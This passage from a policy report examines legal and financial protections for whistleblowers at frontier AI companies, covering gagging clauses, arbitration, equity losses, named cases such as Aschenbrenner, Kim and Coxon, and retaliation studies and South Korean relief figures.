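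On the same day, the BBC ran an interview with Sofia Liguori, a London research engineer who had just resigned after three years at the company. She objected to its increasing work with the American and Israeli militaries. International Business Times UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals* quotes her as saying that colleagues feared retaliation and damage to their careers. *Google faces exodus after AI workers resign over tech giant's military contracts* (Paul, 2026) reports that Kirsch also linked the contracts to the silence, writing that staff were afraid to discuss AI safety because they could not publicly criticise the company.

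Liguori's interview prompted colleagues in Britain to check their own contracts, and some found the same clause. Dozens joined a discussion on an internal messaging platform, where some posted an emoji reading "1984". One employee told The Washington Post that the public often learns about harm from AI only through insiders, according to NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*.

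A Google executive told staff on 30 October that the company would not enforce the clause against people who had left. On 3 November a spokesperson said that contracts for new hires no longer banned them from criticising the company after they left. New hires still can't criticise Google while they work there, and the clause remains in existing contracts. In its statement, Google did not say whether it would amend them.

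Staff asked for an amendment because it would give them legal certainty. An English court might well hold Google to the executive's promise if a former employee had relied on it. But the employee would first have to risk being sued and then persuade the court that the promise was clear enough to bind the company.

The reports don't establish how widespread the clause is, since The Washington Post reviewed one contract and interviewed two current employees. They also include no example of Google suing anyone under it. They are much stronger evidence that the clause worried people than that Google used it to punish them.

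Liguori and Kirsch also differ from Ruth because they resigned. British law lets an employee who resigns claim unfair dismissal only if the employer seriously broke the contract, and a disagreement over military customers would rarely be enough. Most payment schemes in whistleblower laws would therefore pay nothing to someone who leaves on principle before the employer retaliates.

### How an unenforceable clause silences people

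Section 43J of Britain's Employment Rights Act already voids Google DeepMind's clause insofar as it would prevent a protected disclosure. One employee doubted that Google could enforce the clause and concluded that it must be meant "to basically intimidate people".

A clause can deter employees from reporting concerns even if nobody intended it to. LawAI suggests that some companies draft very broad agreements because covering too much seems safer. New employees rarely refuse a job over a paragraph in the hiring papers. Years later, an employee with something to report has to work out whether her information qualifies for protection, whether she has chosen the right recipient, and whether a judge would agree on both. She may be unable to ask colleagues for advice without revealing her plans.

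Suppose Ruth holds vested shares worth $2 million and her lawyer sees a 90% chance that a court would throw out a clause like OpenAI's. Speaking out would still carry an expected loss of $200,000, plus legal fees, and would gain her no money, so her lawyer could sensibly advise her to keep quiet on financial grounds.

OpenAI's non-disparagement clause was especially effective because the company controlled the equity. To enforce an ordinary one, a company has to sue the former employee and prove its loss. OpenAI could instead have cancelled the equity and left the former employee to sue. Vox also reported that the company's documents gave it wide power to exclude former employees from share sales, which could have made their equity nearly worthless even if it wasn't cancelled.

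Laws that only void such a clause help people who know their rights and are willing to test them, but Gitau and colleagues argue that a larger group stays silent. California goes further. Section 1102.5 bars employers from adopting policies that prevent protected reports, and SB 53 bars frontier developers from making contracts that prevent covered employees from reporting catastrophic risks. Both laws leave companies free to restrict public criticism that falls outside those protections, which is most of what the "Right to Warn" signatories wanted to allow.

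A duty to compensate whistleblowers does not solve this problem, because someone who stays silent for fear of breaking her contract has suffered no retaliation to claim for.

### Arbitration

Many American employment contracts require arbitration, in which a private arbitrator replaces the judge and jury. Hearings are usually closed, each side sees fewer of the other's documents, and courts can rarely overturn the result.

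The documents could matter most to Ruth. Her company says it dismissed her for mishandling confidential information, and the best evidence against that might be an email in which her managers discuss how to get rid of her. She has a better chance of getting that email in court than in arbitration. But arbitration is often faster, which helps someone without a salary. In *Armendariz* (2000), the California Supreme Court also held that, for statutory rights that employees can't waive, the arbitrator must be able to award everything a court could and the employer must pay the costs particular to arbitration.

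Whether the company can insist on arbitration depends on which law Ruth uses. Since 2010, Sarbanes-Oxley has invalidated advance agreements to arbitrate claims under its whistleblower section, and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would do the same for its own claims. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code has no such rule. California tried to stop employers from making arbitration a condition of employment, but a federal appeals court decided in 2023 that federal arbitration law overrides the ban. Ruth might therefore have to argue her main California claim in private arbitration.

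She could still ask a court for interim relief before the arbitrator decided, but under California's arbitration rules she would have to show that the eventual award might be ineffectual without it. A judge might be satisfied if she risked losing her visa or her home, but perhaps not if she had only lost salary, because the company could repay that later.

Closed hearings also keep the next researcher with a bad test result from knowing whether the company has already settled or lost several retaliation cases. Google stopped requiring its employees to arbitrate employment disputes in 2019 after a staff protest. Other frontier developers' employment contracts are private, so it is harder to establish what they do. In Britain, a contract generally can't keep an employee out of an employment tribunal.

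### The companies' whistleblowing policies

Companies also make promises to whistleblowers in their internal policies. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January, encourages staff to report anything that might break the law or company rules, or create a serious health or safety risk to customers, society or OpenAI. It allows anonymous reports and says the company does not tolerate retaliation against people who raise concerns in good faith. OpenAI (2026) says in its announcement that the policy protects the right to raise issues about AI safety.

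This wording covers more than SB 53 because it requires neither a breach of law nor a catastrophe. It would cover Ruth's cyberattack results if she worked at OpenAI and reported them internally. It is less clear whether she could enforce it. California courts sometimes treat a company's policies as part of the employment contract, but are reluctant to if the employee has signed a statement that either side may end the job at any time.

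OpenAI already had this policy when it dismissed the three safety researchers in autumn 2026. The two sides disagree about the reason, so it isn't established that OpenAI broke its promise. As the dispute shows, an employer's motive can be contested under a promise not to retaliate, just as it can under a statute.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, scored companies' policies out of 10 in its *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025). The table gives the overall average and three of the individual scores from November 2025.

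| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall average | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Range of people protected | 10 | 3 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Access to the policy for everyone it covers | 0 | 10 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Information about reporting outside the company | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 3 |

The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Z.ai averaged 0.0, and Alibaba 0.5. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had similar totals but different weaknesses. OpenAI's policy was easy to find but protected relatively few kinds of people, whereas the Institute's standard includes contractors, suppliers, shareholders, job applicants, former staff and colleagues who help with a report. Anthropic and Google scored full marks for coverage, but contractors can't rely on that coverage if they can't read the policy.

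At that time OpenAI was the only one of these companies with a fully public whistleblowing policy. Anthropic and xAI told the Future of Life Institute that their policies were not public, and Z.ai declined to answer, according to the Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025). The Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) found no public policy at Google DeepMind either.

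Anthropic has since decided to publish its policy, so its score of 0 for access is out of date. The AI Whistleblower Initiative welcomed the decision and said that Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and the French developer Mistral had published either nothing or only fragments. The Information reports that one unnamed company responded to the initiative's campaign for publication with a cease-and-desist letter.

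Even a published policy is little evidence of how managers behave. An earlier comparison, AI Whistleblower Initiative's *AI Companies*, found that none of six developers was open about the outcomes of its whistleblowing system. A researcher deciding whether to trust such a system would want to know how many people had reported a safety problem, what the company did about it, and how many of them still worked there a year later. She would also need to know whom the company counted as a whistleblower. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* observes that technology companies sometimes dispute whether a critic is a whistleblower or just a disgruntled employee.

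### Pay in shares

Equity usually vests over four years. Under a common schedule, an employee receives nothing if she leaves during the first year, gets a quarter of the grant on her first anniversary, and earns the rest in monthly or quarterly instalments. Frontier developers grant equity in several forms. Gitau and colleagues report that OpenAI has used restricted stock units, which are promises to deliver shares, and profit participation units, which give the holder a claim on the company's profits. Other companies grant stock options, which let an employee buy shares at a fixed price.

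Vested equity is safer than unvested equity, but an employee can still lose it. Someone with options often has only about 90 days after leaving to buy the shares, and may need a large sum to cover the purchase and the tax. Many equity plans cancel even vested options if the company dismisses the holder for serious misconduct. Ruth's company gave mishandling confidential information as its reason for dismissing her, so under such a plan she could lose far more than her salary.

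#### Putting a value on the loss

Suppose Ruth's company grants her shares worth $1.12 million when she joins, vesting evenly over four years, and dismisses her after 18 months. At the original share price, she has $420,000 in vested shares and loses $700,000 in unvested ones.

Her loss would grow to $2.1 million if the shares tripled in value before her case ended, or shrink to $350,000 if they fell by half. The court would have to decide whether to value the shares on the day of the dismissal, on the dates they would have vested or on the day of the ruling. Because researchers in her field often change jobs, it would also have to decide whether she would have stayed for the remaining 30 months.

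Unlike shares in a public company, shares in a private company have no daily market price. The usual evidence of their value is the price that investors paid in the latest funding round or that employees received when the company last organised a share sale. Investors often get shares with better rights than employees do, so their price may overstate what Ruth's shares were worth. It may also be a year old. She could face an expert witness who argues that nobody can know the value of shares she was never free to sell.

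This uncertainty affects whether employees report, as well as how much they are eventually awarded. Gitau and colleagues say that employees can accumulate equity worth several times their salary and may lose most of their savings if their employer retaliates. Those who have stayed longest tend to have the most to lose and to know the most about what the company is doing.

#### The figures for Anthropic

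Gitau and colleagues report that Anthropic's engineers earn a median of about $557,000 a year, 44 to 57% of it in equity. They attribute these figures to self-reported compensation data but don't say who collected the data, how many engineers took part or when, so readers can't check the figures against the original.

Such data usually come from websites where employees enter their own pay, and people with impressive offers may be more likely to share them. Some may enter the value of their shares on the day they joined and others the current value, which can differ greatly at a fast-growing company. The median also leaves out contractors who label data for an hourly wage.

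Even if equity actually made up only a third of what Ruth earned each year, a remedy limited to salary would omit that third.

#### What courts have decided

American courts have not settled on one answer. In *Greene v. Safeway Stores* (2000), a federal appeals court upheld an award to a supermarket executive for the gains he missed because his dismissal forced him to exercise his stock options early. That was an age discrimination case, and his loss was easier to calculate than Ruth's would be because Safeway was a public company with a daily share price.

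California's decisions are less favorable to employees. In *Schachter v. Citigroup* (2009), the state's Supreme Court held that an employee who resigned before his restricted shares vested had not earned them, so the bank did not owe him their value as unpaid wages. More recently, *Shah v. Skillz* held that stock options are not wages. But both cases concerned the meaning of wages, so they don't prevent a whistleblower from claiming lost equity as ordinary damages for an unlawful dismissal, or from suing for breach of the equity agreement itself.

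Gitau and colleagues think the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would probably let employees recover vested equity and count unvested equity towards damages or doubled back pay. But an employee who can't be sure of this may decide not to report.

### People outside ordinary employment

#### Contractors

A contractor who tests models for a frontier developer often has no unvested equity and a right to at most a few weeks' notice. The company may not need to dismiss her, because it can let her contract expire. To win compensation, she would have to show that the company would have renewed the contract if she had not blown the whistle, which is harder than showing that she lost an existing job. Her provable loss may also be small. An award of a few months' fees would be a minor expense for the company and might not cover her legal fees.

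#### Outside evaluators

Researchers at independent evaluation organisations may discover selective reporting of test results. Gitau and colleagues also mention tests whose design would understate what a model can do, misleading statements to regulators, and the release of a model despite serious warnings.

An AI developer controls outside evaluators' access to its models, though it doesn't employ their researchers. If it withdrew that access after a researcher's critical report, the whole evaluation organisation could lose its work, including colleagues who had nothing to do with the report. The organisation's managers may therefore discourage such a report without any pressure from the developer. Back pay is a poor remedy because the researcher may keep her salary but lose the ability to do her job.

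The Sarbanes-Oxley Act once had similar gaps. Over 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints under the law failed, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary rather than the listed company, according to two senators cited by Gitau and colleagues. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010. Four years later, in *Lawson v. FMR*, the Supreme Court held that it also protects employees of a public company's contractors. But the employees in *Lawson* were suing their own employers, so the ruling is less useful to an evaluator whose complaint is against the developer.

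Section 4712 of title 41 of the U.S. Code may already protect some of these researchers. It covers employees of organisations with federal contracts or grants, including subcontractors, who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It could apply to an evaluator with a government grant or a developer that sells to civilian agencies. A similar statute covers defence contractors. An employer might argue that the danger must relate to the government's contract. The law also forbids retaliation only by certain employers, so a developer with no federal work could fall outside it.

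#### Visa holders

A foreign researcher on an H-1B visa generally has up to 60 days after her job ends to find another sponsor, change her immigration status or leave the United States. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, she would have to wait 180 days before she could take an undecided complaint to court. The 60-day limit also applies to the O-1 visa, for people of extraordinary ability, and the L-1, for employees whom a company transfers from abroad. An L-1 holder is in the weakest position because she can work only for the company that transferred her or its affiliates. Another AI company would have to obtain a different visa to hire her.

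Researchers in London face much the same problem, since the British government normally gives sponsored workers 60 days after it cancels their permission to stay.

Under American law, an employer that dismisses an H-1B or O-1 employee before her authorised stay ends must offer her the reasonable cost of her journey home, whatever the reason for the dismissal. She doesn't have to prove retaliation, so she can get the money in time for it to help. But the duty covers only her own transport, not her family's tickets, a broken lease or a salary while she looks for work. The money is also for leaving the country, and she may need to stay to pursue her claim.

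## What happened to people who spoke up

Several people have lost jobs or shares after warning about safety at AI companies. Few of their disputes have reached a court, so most of what outsiders know comes from their own accounts and from brief statements by their former employers.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner at OpenAI

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI systems more capable than themselves. In 2023 he wrote an internal memo arguing that the company's security was far too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its models and research secrets. He later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he first showed it to colleagues and some senior managers. After a serious security incident, he also sent it to members of the board, and HR gave him a formal warning for doing so.

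OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. He said the supposed leak was a document of ideas about safety and security that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment, after removing anything he thought sensitive. He also said the company told him it was dismissing him, rather than warning him again, because of a memo he had written about its security. OpenAI denied that his concerns had led to his departure and disputed his description of its security.

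Aschenbrenner said that close to $1 million in equity was at stake and that he refused to sign the exit agreement tied to it. He may have kept the equity that had already vested, because OpenAI promised soon afterwards not to cancel vested equity.

In 2024, California law probably would not have protected him for the memo, because section 1102.5 covers only reports of suspected breaches of law, and weak security is not generally illegal in itself. He would have a better argument today because SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased models from theft, so an employee who says the company is breaking those promises is reporting a breach of law. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover the memo more directly, because it explicitly includes security lapses of this kind.

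None of these laws would protect him for sending a document to outside researchers. But if a court believed his account of what the company told him, he would easily pass the American test of causation, because the memo would be the reason he was dismissed rather than warned. OpenAI would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him just for sending the document. A British tribunal looks for the main reason for a dismissal, and it could decide against him on the same facts.

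Aschenbrenner later founded an investment firm that manages more than $1 billion. Even a successful claim might have brought him little beyond the equity, because a court would have subtracted his new earnings from the award.

### Devin Kim at xAI

Devin Kim joined Elon Musk's AI company xAI in 2024 as one of its first engineers. He later led work on tools for post-training, the stage when developers shape how a trained model behaves. Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?* reports his claim that he repeatedly warned executives about releasing the company's chatbot, Grok, without proper safeguards. In mid-September 2025, he was about to present his safety findings and recommendations when his supervisor, xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, told him they should "go [their] separate ways".

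Kim sued xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, in June 2026. He says that Musk wanted proper safety testing and that Ba ignored Musk's instructions. He also alleges that Ba misrepresented figures about one model to avoid an audit required by EU rules, and that Ba once told him that "AI will kill us all anyway".

Neither company had responded to the lawsuit when NDTV's *Elon Musk's XAI Accused Of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* described it, so these remain one side's allegations. Kim cites an incident in which Grok likened itself to Hitler. xAI had earlier apologised for it and blamed outdated code and manipulation by users.

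Kim's first claim in *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, 2026) is for retaliation under section 1102.5. If he wins, xAI will have to compensate him for his losses from the dismissal. The statute covers complaints to a supervisor. Any protected complaint he made after Grok's Hitler episode in July 2025 would also fall within California's 90-day presumption of retaliation, which helps his case.

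His main difficulty will be showing that he reported a breach of law. He alleges in the lawsuit that he warned that neglecting safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts", including discrimination and the spread of weapons of mass destruction. That is a prediction, and a judge may want evidence that he reported something the company had already done. The alleged deception over the audit is more concrete, but section 1102.5 refers to federal, state and local law, not European rules.

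SB 53 might have covered his warning about weapons better, but it took effect more than three months after he lost his job. It also protects only employees responsible for managing critical safety risks, and someone who leads work on research tools may not qualify.

Kim is asking for unspecified compensatory and punitive damages. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, made him its president shortly before he sued, so his new salary will probably reduce his claim for lost pay from then on. His shares could matter more than his lost pay. SpaceX planned to list on the stock market three days after he sued. If his xAI equity would have become SpaceX stock, a court could value it at its market price, which would avoid some of the dispute Ruth faces over how to value shares in a private company.

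OpenAI dismissed the three safety researchers in autumn 2026, after SB 53 took effect, so they have a legal option that Kim lacks. But it may not bring them any lost pay. To recover lost pay under section 1102.5, they would have to show that the safety concerns they raised included a suspected breach of law.

### Jacob Coxon at Anthropic

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training a model. In posts on X, quoted in Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up*, he wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly" and that both were "gambling with our lives". He called for more coordination between companies and suggested that they might need to pause improving their models temporarily.

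Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and that employees' equity starts to vest only after six. He therefore left without any Anthropic shares, although he still has equity in OpenAI. Based on the pay figures that Gitau and colleagues cite for Anthropic's engineers, six months of equity would be worth roughly $120,000 to $160,000, but Coxon's grant may have been quite different.

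Anthropic did not dismiss him, and he told Mills he had not seen it compromise safety to beat its competitors. He worried about what the pressure to race would lead companies to do. A spokesperson said Anthropic would keep testing its models for dangerous abilities and wanted to work with the industry on the pace of releases, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings*.

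Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, replied publicly that Coxon was correct (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He wrote this while still working at Anthropic, so at least one senior employee felt able to criticise the industry in public, though a junior employee with unvested shares may feel less secure.

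None of the American, British, European, South Korean or South African compensation provisions would cover Coxon's lost equity. The most basic obstacle is that Anthropic did nothing to punish him, but he also gave his warning to the public and did not identify a breach of law.

His warning nevertheless drew a wider response from American lawmakers than earlier statements by AI company staff, according to The Straits Times. Within days, senators and representatives from both parties called for new rules. A confidential report to an agency would have been legally safer for him, but it probably wouldn't have had the same political effect.

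### When the law treats a resignation as a dismissal

Aschenbrenner's and Kim's employers ended their jobs, while Coxon chose to leave, as did Liguori and Kirsch at Google DeepMind. This difference usually determines whether anyone owes a whistleblower money.

An employer can't avoid liability by making a job unbearable until the employee quits. The law treats the resignation as a dismissal, known as constructive dismissal (constructive discharge in the United States). In *Turner v. Anheuser-Busch* (1994), California's leading case, the state's Supreme Court held that the employer must have intentionally created or knowingly permitted working conditions so intolerable that a reasonable person in the employee's position would have felt compelled to resign.

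Turner had complained about illegal conduct by colleagues at a brewing company. He later received a bad performance review, resigned and sued. He lost because the court held that neither a poor review nor illegal conduct in a workplace is enough by itself to make a job intolerable. A researcher who resigns because she can't in good conscience help build a dangerous model would probably lose for the same reason. She would have a much stronger claim if her managers had ordered her to falsify a safety test.

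Suppose Ruth's company had kept her on after her report but taken away her access to its models, moved her to editing training manuals and told her colleagues to avoid her. A court might not consider any one of these intolerable, but several months of all three could be enough.

In Britain, courts read a duty of trust into every employment contract, so punishing an employee for a protected disclosure can be a serious enough breach for her to resign and claim unfair dismissal. She must leave because of the breach and not wait too long.

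Whistleblowers who resign too early can lose compensation. If Ruth's company unlawfully demoted her and she quit the next day, an American court might compensate her for the demotion but not for the salary she would have earned after she left. Staying could strengthen her case, but she would have to put up with more of the treatment that made her want to leave.

Sometimes the employer and employee disagree about whether the employee resigned. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, clashed with managers in 2020 over a paper on the risks of large language models. She told them she would arrange a date to leave if they didn't meet certain conditions. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately, while Gebru said that Google had fired her. A court deciding a dismissal claim would have had to determine whether she had resigned or was still negotiating.

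There is a case for compensating people who resign on principle, since unvested shares give them a strong reason to stay and keep quiet. But a company could hardly tell them from employees who left for a better job. It would also be paying for a decision it had done nothing unlawful to cause. Coxon's departure illustrates the problem, because he objected to the direction of the whole industry and did not accuse his employer of a particular act.

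### The cases that campaigners have collected

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) reviewed more than 70 cases related to AI safety and published accounts of 22. The accounts cover large technology companies as well as frontier developers. Six of the accounts are about named people, including Kokotajlo, Gebru and Frances Haugen, who disclosed internal Facebook documents about the harm caused by the company's products.

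Three of the six people who spoke up founded organisations that now work to hold AI companies to account, and one still works for the company where they raised concerns. Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at the carmaker Tesla, won two legal cases and about £10,000 in compensation but remains unemployed.

In all six cases, the person first tried to raise the problem inside the company, and the company later changed something. These cases may not be typical, because a collection built around well-documented cases will tend to leave out people whose companies ignored them. AIWI invited the whistleblowers to comment on their accounts but did not ask the companies to corroborate them.

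The other 16 cases come from insiders who spoke anonymously to journalists between March 2025 and February 2026. Six concern OpenAI and five concern xAI. In one of the OpenAI cases, sources said that the company's security staff had built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal messages, email and documents, and used it to identify employees who could have leaked information to the press.

Employees who stay anonymous may not need compensation, because an employer can't easily punish someone it hasn't identified. But if the employer does identify them, most of the American laws that might help Ruth would not protect a disclosure to a journalist. Employees who go to the press to stay anonymous could therefore end up with the weakest claim to compensation.

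### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) tried to find out how often whistleblowers suffer retaliation, among other things. They drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one on Wikipedia and one by the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries.

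For each case, Beri read interviews, press reports and academic work, typically for 90 to 180 minutes, and filled in 58 fields about the person, the organisation, the wrongdoing and what followed. The table shows the main results. In each range, the lower figure counts only clear cases, and the higher figure also includes cases the sources left uncertain.

| Finding | Share of cases | Number out of 30 |
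|---|---|---|
| Any retaliation | 57–67% | 17–20 |
| Harassment | 27–37% | 8–11 |
| Unjust dismissal | 20–30% | 6–9 |
| Death threats | 13–23% | 4–7 |
| Harm to career | 43–57% | 13–17 |
| Little or no effect on career | 23–40% | 7–12 |
| Benefit to career | 17–30% | 5–9 |
| Moral motive | At least 87% | At least 26 |
| Financial motive | 27% | 8 |
| Grudge as a motive | At least 33% | At least 10 |
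| Fear of retaliation | 43–83% | 13–25 |

Most of these whistleblowers suffered retaliation, but fewer than a third unjustly lost their jobs. At least 13 had their careers harmed and at most nine were unjustly dismissed, so at least four were harmed without being unjustly dismissed. A law that paid only people who had lost their jobs would not cover them. Even where they can claim for demotion or harassment, they have usually lost less pay than people who were dismissed, so a claim may not be worth a lawyer's fee.

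Half of the 30 first reported the problem inside their organisation, while at least 83% made their final report to someone outside it. An employer may therefore learn about the complaint and punish the employee for it before she contacts any authority. A statute that protects only reports to the government would not yet protect her.

#### Motives

Eight of the 30 people had a financial motive. Five stood to gain from outside the organisation, for example through a reward, and five from within it, for example as auditors whose job was to find problems. Two belonged to both groups. Only four of the 30 used a legal procedure through which they could have received money, so the low figure can't show that money matters little to whistleblowers.

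The figure for moral motives is harder to interpret. Beri and Baker compared several points of view because whistleblowers have an interest in appearing selfless. They still found 26 people with a moral motive, four unclear cases and nobody without one. Nearly all whistleblowers may act partly from conscience. But people who write lists of notable whistleblowers may also prefer heroes, or it could be possible to credit almost anyone who reports wrongdoing with some moral purpose.

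If the finding is right, it supports compensating whistleblowers for their losses. Someone who already wants to report a danger may not need a reward, but she still has to pay her rent if the company fires her. At least 13 people in the sample worried about retaliation but reported anyway.

#### Famous and successful cases

Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample contains only famous cases in which the report succeeded. Newspapers are more likely to cover whistleblowers whose employers harassed them, so the sample could overstate how common retaliation is. But whistleblowers whose reports led to action may find work more easily afterwards than those whose reports were ignored, so the sample could also understate the damage to careers.

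The sample is also small. Even if the 30 cases were a random selection of all whistleblowers, the usual margin of error would put the true rate of retaliation anywhere from about 40% to 80%.

Few of the cases closely resemble Ruth's. The median organisation had an estimated 38,425 employees, far more than a typical frontier developer, and 43% of the cases concerned governments. One in five came from intelligence work, where a leak can lead to prison. Erin Brockovich, by contrast, exposed water pollution by an energy company and received $2.5 million as part of her fee from the settlement. She had never worked for the company, so it couldn't dismiss her.

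For AI researchers, the study is therefore good evidence that even people whose warnings prove useful often face retaliation, but much weaker evidence about how likely a particular researcher is to suffer it. Beri and Baker expect AI whistleblowers to lose more than most whistleblowers, because they may give up lucrative careers in a small industry where people know one another. That is plausible, although Aschenbrenner and Kim both found prominent new positions.

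### Health and income afterwards

Some of the best evidence on whistleblowers' health comes from interviews that Kesselheim and colleagues published in 2010. They spoke with 26 people who had reported fraud by drug companies and sued under the False Claims Act. According to Beri and Baker, 13 of them described stress-related health problems, including panic attacks, insomnia and anxiety.

At least eight of those who had worked for the companies described devastating financial consequences, even though they eventually received settlements. They often waited years for the money, and some spent their savings in the meantime. Even a large payment can't undo years of insomnia, so the timing of compensation may affect the health of someone like Ruth as well as her finances.

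The 26 people interviewed described their own health, and there was no comparison group of colleagues who had stayed silent. Some might have become ill even if they had not spoken up, particularly after discovering fraud at work. The interviews also don't provide a year-by-year record of earnings, which a court would need to judge how much income a whistleblower typically loses.

Legal delay may add to the strain. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) reports that John Barnett, who raised safety problems at Boeing, waited nearly four years for the Labor Department to investigate his retaliation claim. After three more years of proceedings, he died by suicide while giving evidence before trial. Nobody can tell from one case how much the delay contributed to his death, but the possibility is a reason to take support during a case seriously. Barnett's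 claim came under the airline law whose procedures the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would adopt.

### People who stayed silent

Every case so far involves someone who spoke up, so the cases don't show how many people discovered a danger and said nothing. Suppose ten people at AI companies each report a serious danger and six of them suffer retaliation. The retaliation rate in a collection of these cases would be 60% whether 90 other people had discovered dangers and said nothing or 990 had.

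Counting cases can also make a good law look like a failure. Suppose that with better protection, 40 of the 100 report and the retaliation rate falls to 25%. Retaliation cases would rise from six to ten, even though each person who reported would be much safer than before.

Beri and Baker tried to allow for this by recording what they could about colleagues who knew of the wrongdoing and kept quiet. They used the information to judge the whistleblowers' motives but considered it too sparse and imprecise to publish separately.

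Wilson and colleagues describe an anonymous survey of AI company staff by the group now called the AI Whistleblower Initiative. Respondents did not know where to report concerns, or feared retaliation if they used existing channels. One expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation". Another knew of no way to report to the government and believed that doing so would have breached a confidentiality agreement. A third thought an anonymous disclosure to journalists might work best for an urgent problem, but would have preferred a more structured channel.

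The first answer raises a problem for any scheme based on dismissal, because an employer can leave someone out of an important project or give her a slightly smaller share grant without causing a loss she could easily prove. The second answer describes someone who may have had more protection than she thought, since several laws override confidentiality agreements for certain reports. A duty to compensate her would not have helped if she didn't know about it.

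The AI Whistleblower Initiative interviewed current and former employees and contractors of frontier developers and reports that a large share did not know about or understand their company's internal system for reporting concerns. Some suspected that a report would achieve nothing or might even be a trap. One former insider said that managers would automatically learn if an employee took training on how to report. Employees may also have structural reasons for distrust. Transformer points out that OpenAI's reporting channels run through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company.

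Wilson and colleagues described the survey results and quoted some answers but gave no sample size or percentages, and the initiative doesn't quantify its "large share" either. The answers show that these fears exist in the industry but not how common they are. The initiative also campaigns for stronger protection, so people who distrust their employers may have been more willing to talk to it.

A newer survey, which the AI Whistleblower Initiative developed with Coventry University, could provide better figures. It is open to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and asks what concerns they could raise, what stops them and which channels they might use. Respondents don't have to name their employer. The organisers try to filter out impostors by including questions that only employees of these companies should be able to answer and by checking for inconsistent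 responses.

The initiative plans to publish a report on its survey results but not to compare companies. Even a careful survey will probably miss some of the most frightened employees, because someone afraid to ask her manager about the whistleblowing policy may not trust an anonymous web form either.

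## What claimants and applicants have received

South Korea's Anti-Corruption and Civil Rights Commission (ACRC) has released some of its payment figures, British tribunals publish statistics on how claims end, and several private funds explain what they will pay for. These records are better evidence of how often whistleblowers receive money than of how much of their loss it covers.

### South Korea's relief money in practice

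In 2021 the legislator Hong Seong-guk obtained the Commission's figures for the first ten years of its relief scheme. *Promised Protection for Whistleblowers... Only 15.9 Million Won in Litigation Support* (Moon, 2021) reports that the Commission had paid 15.9 million won (about $11,000) in litigation support since 2011, in only six cases, an average of about $1,900 each. It had paid another 29.2 million won in 18 cases, an average of about $1,100 each, for the other losses on the statutory list, such as treatment, moving and lost wages.

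The Commission paid far more in rewards than in relief. It said the two together came to 10.45 billion won over the ten years, so relief made up about 0.4% of the total. In one round of payments in 2020, a person who had reported a drug company for giving hospitals rebates received 544 million won. Another, who had lost wages after being dismissed for a report, received 3.2 million won (about $2,200), according to Moon's *KRW 955.27 Million Paid to 30 Whistleblowers*. That would have replaced about three days of Ruth's cash salary. Moon doesn't say how much the dismissed worker had lost, so the payment may have covered all of it.

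#### Why so few people received it

The authorities received more than 13 million reports in those ten years, and the Commission made 24 relief payments. This comparison exaggerates the problem, because most of those reports can't have come from employees with a job to lose. The National Assembly Research Service found that few people apply, partly because the procedure is complicated, which suggests that refusals were not the main reason for the low number of payments.

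The size of the payments may be another reason. An employee with a modest therapy bill might not think it worth filling in forms and proving that their report caused the expense. Others may not have needed relief money because the Commission had already ordered their employer to pay their wages.

The scheme's narrow coverage of legal costs before the 2021 amendment may also have discouraged people from applying. The Commission told Hong that the amendment would extend coverage to defamation and false accusation cases, and promised to publicise the scheme better.

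It is hard to tell whether that amendment helped. Four of the six litigation payments were for cases other than lawsuits to reverse retaliation. Moon reports that the scheme didn't cover such cases until April 2021. If so, the Commission made most of its litigation payments within about six months of the change. But the Commission said the wider coverage would start in October 2021, after it had made these payments.

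Later announcements do not show whether people applied for relief money more often after 2021. In December 2023 the Commission said that the authorities had received 18.87 million reports over five years and imposed about 2.39 trillion won in penalties as a result. Asia Economy's *Activation of Proxy Reporting and Expansion of Whistleblower Rewards* gives these totals but none for relief money. The figures also predate the 2024 amendment.

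The Commission can also give an award for a report that serves the public interest even if it brings in no revenue, and the same announcement included a plan to raise the maximum from 200 million to 500 million won (about $350,000). Such an award could matter more to a safety researcher than a share of a penalty, because a report that prevents an accident may never lead to a fine. The researcher would still have to report a breach of one of the listed laws.

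#### The Seoul school case

In 2022, Seoul's education office awarded eight whistleblowers a total of 109.17 million won (about $76,000) in relief for lost wages and legal fees, an average of about $9,500 each. The total was more than twice what the Commission had paid in ten years.

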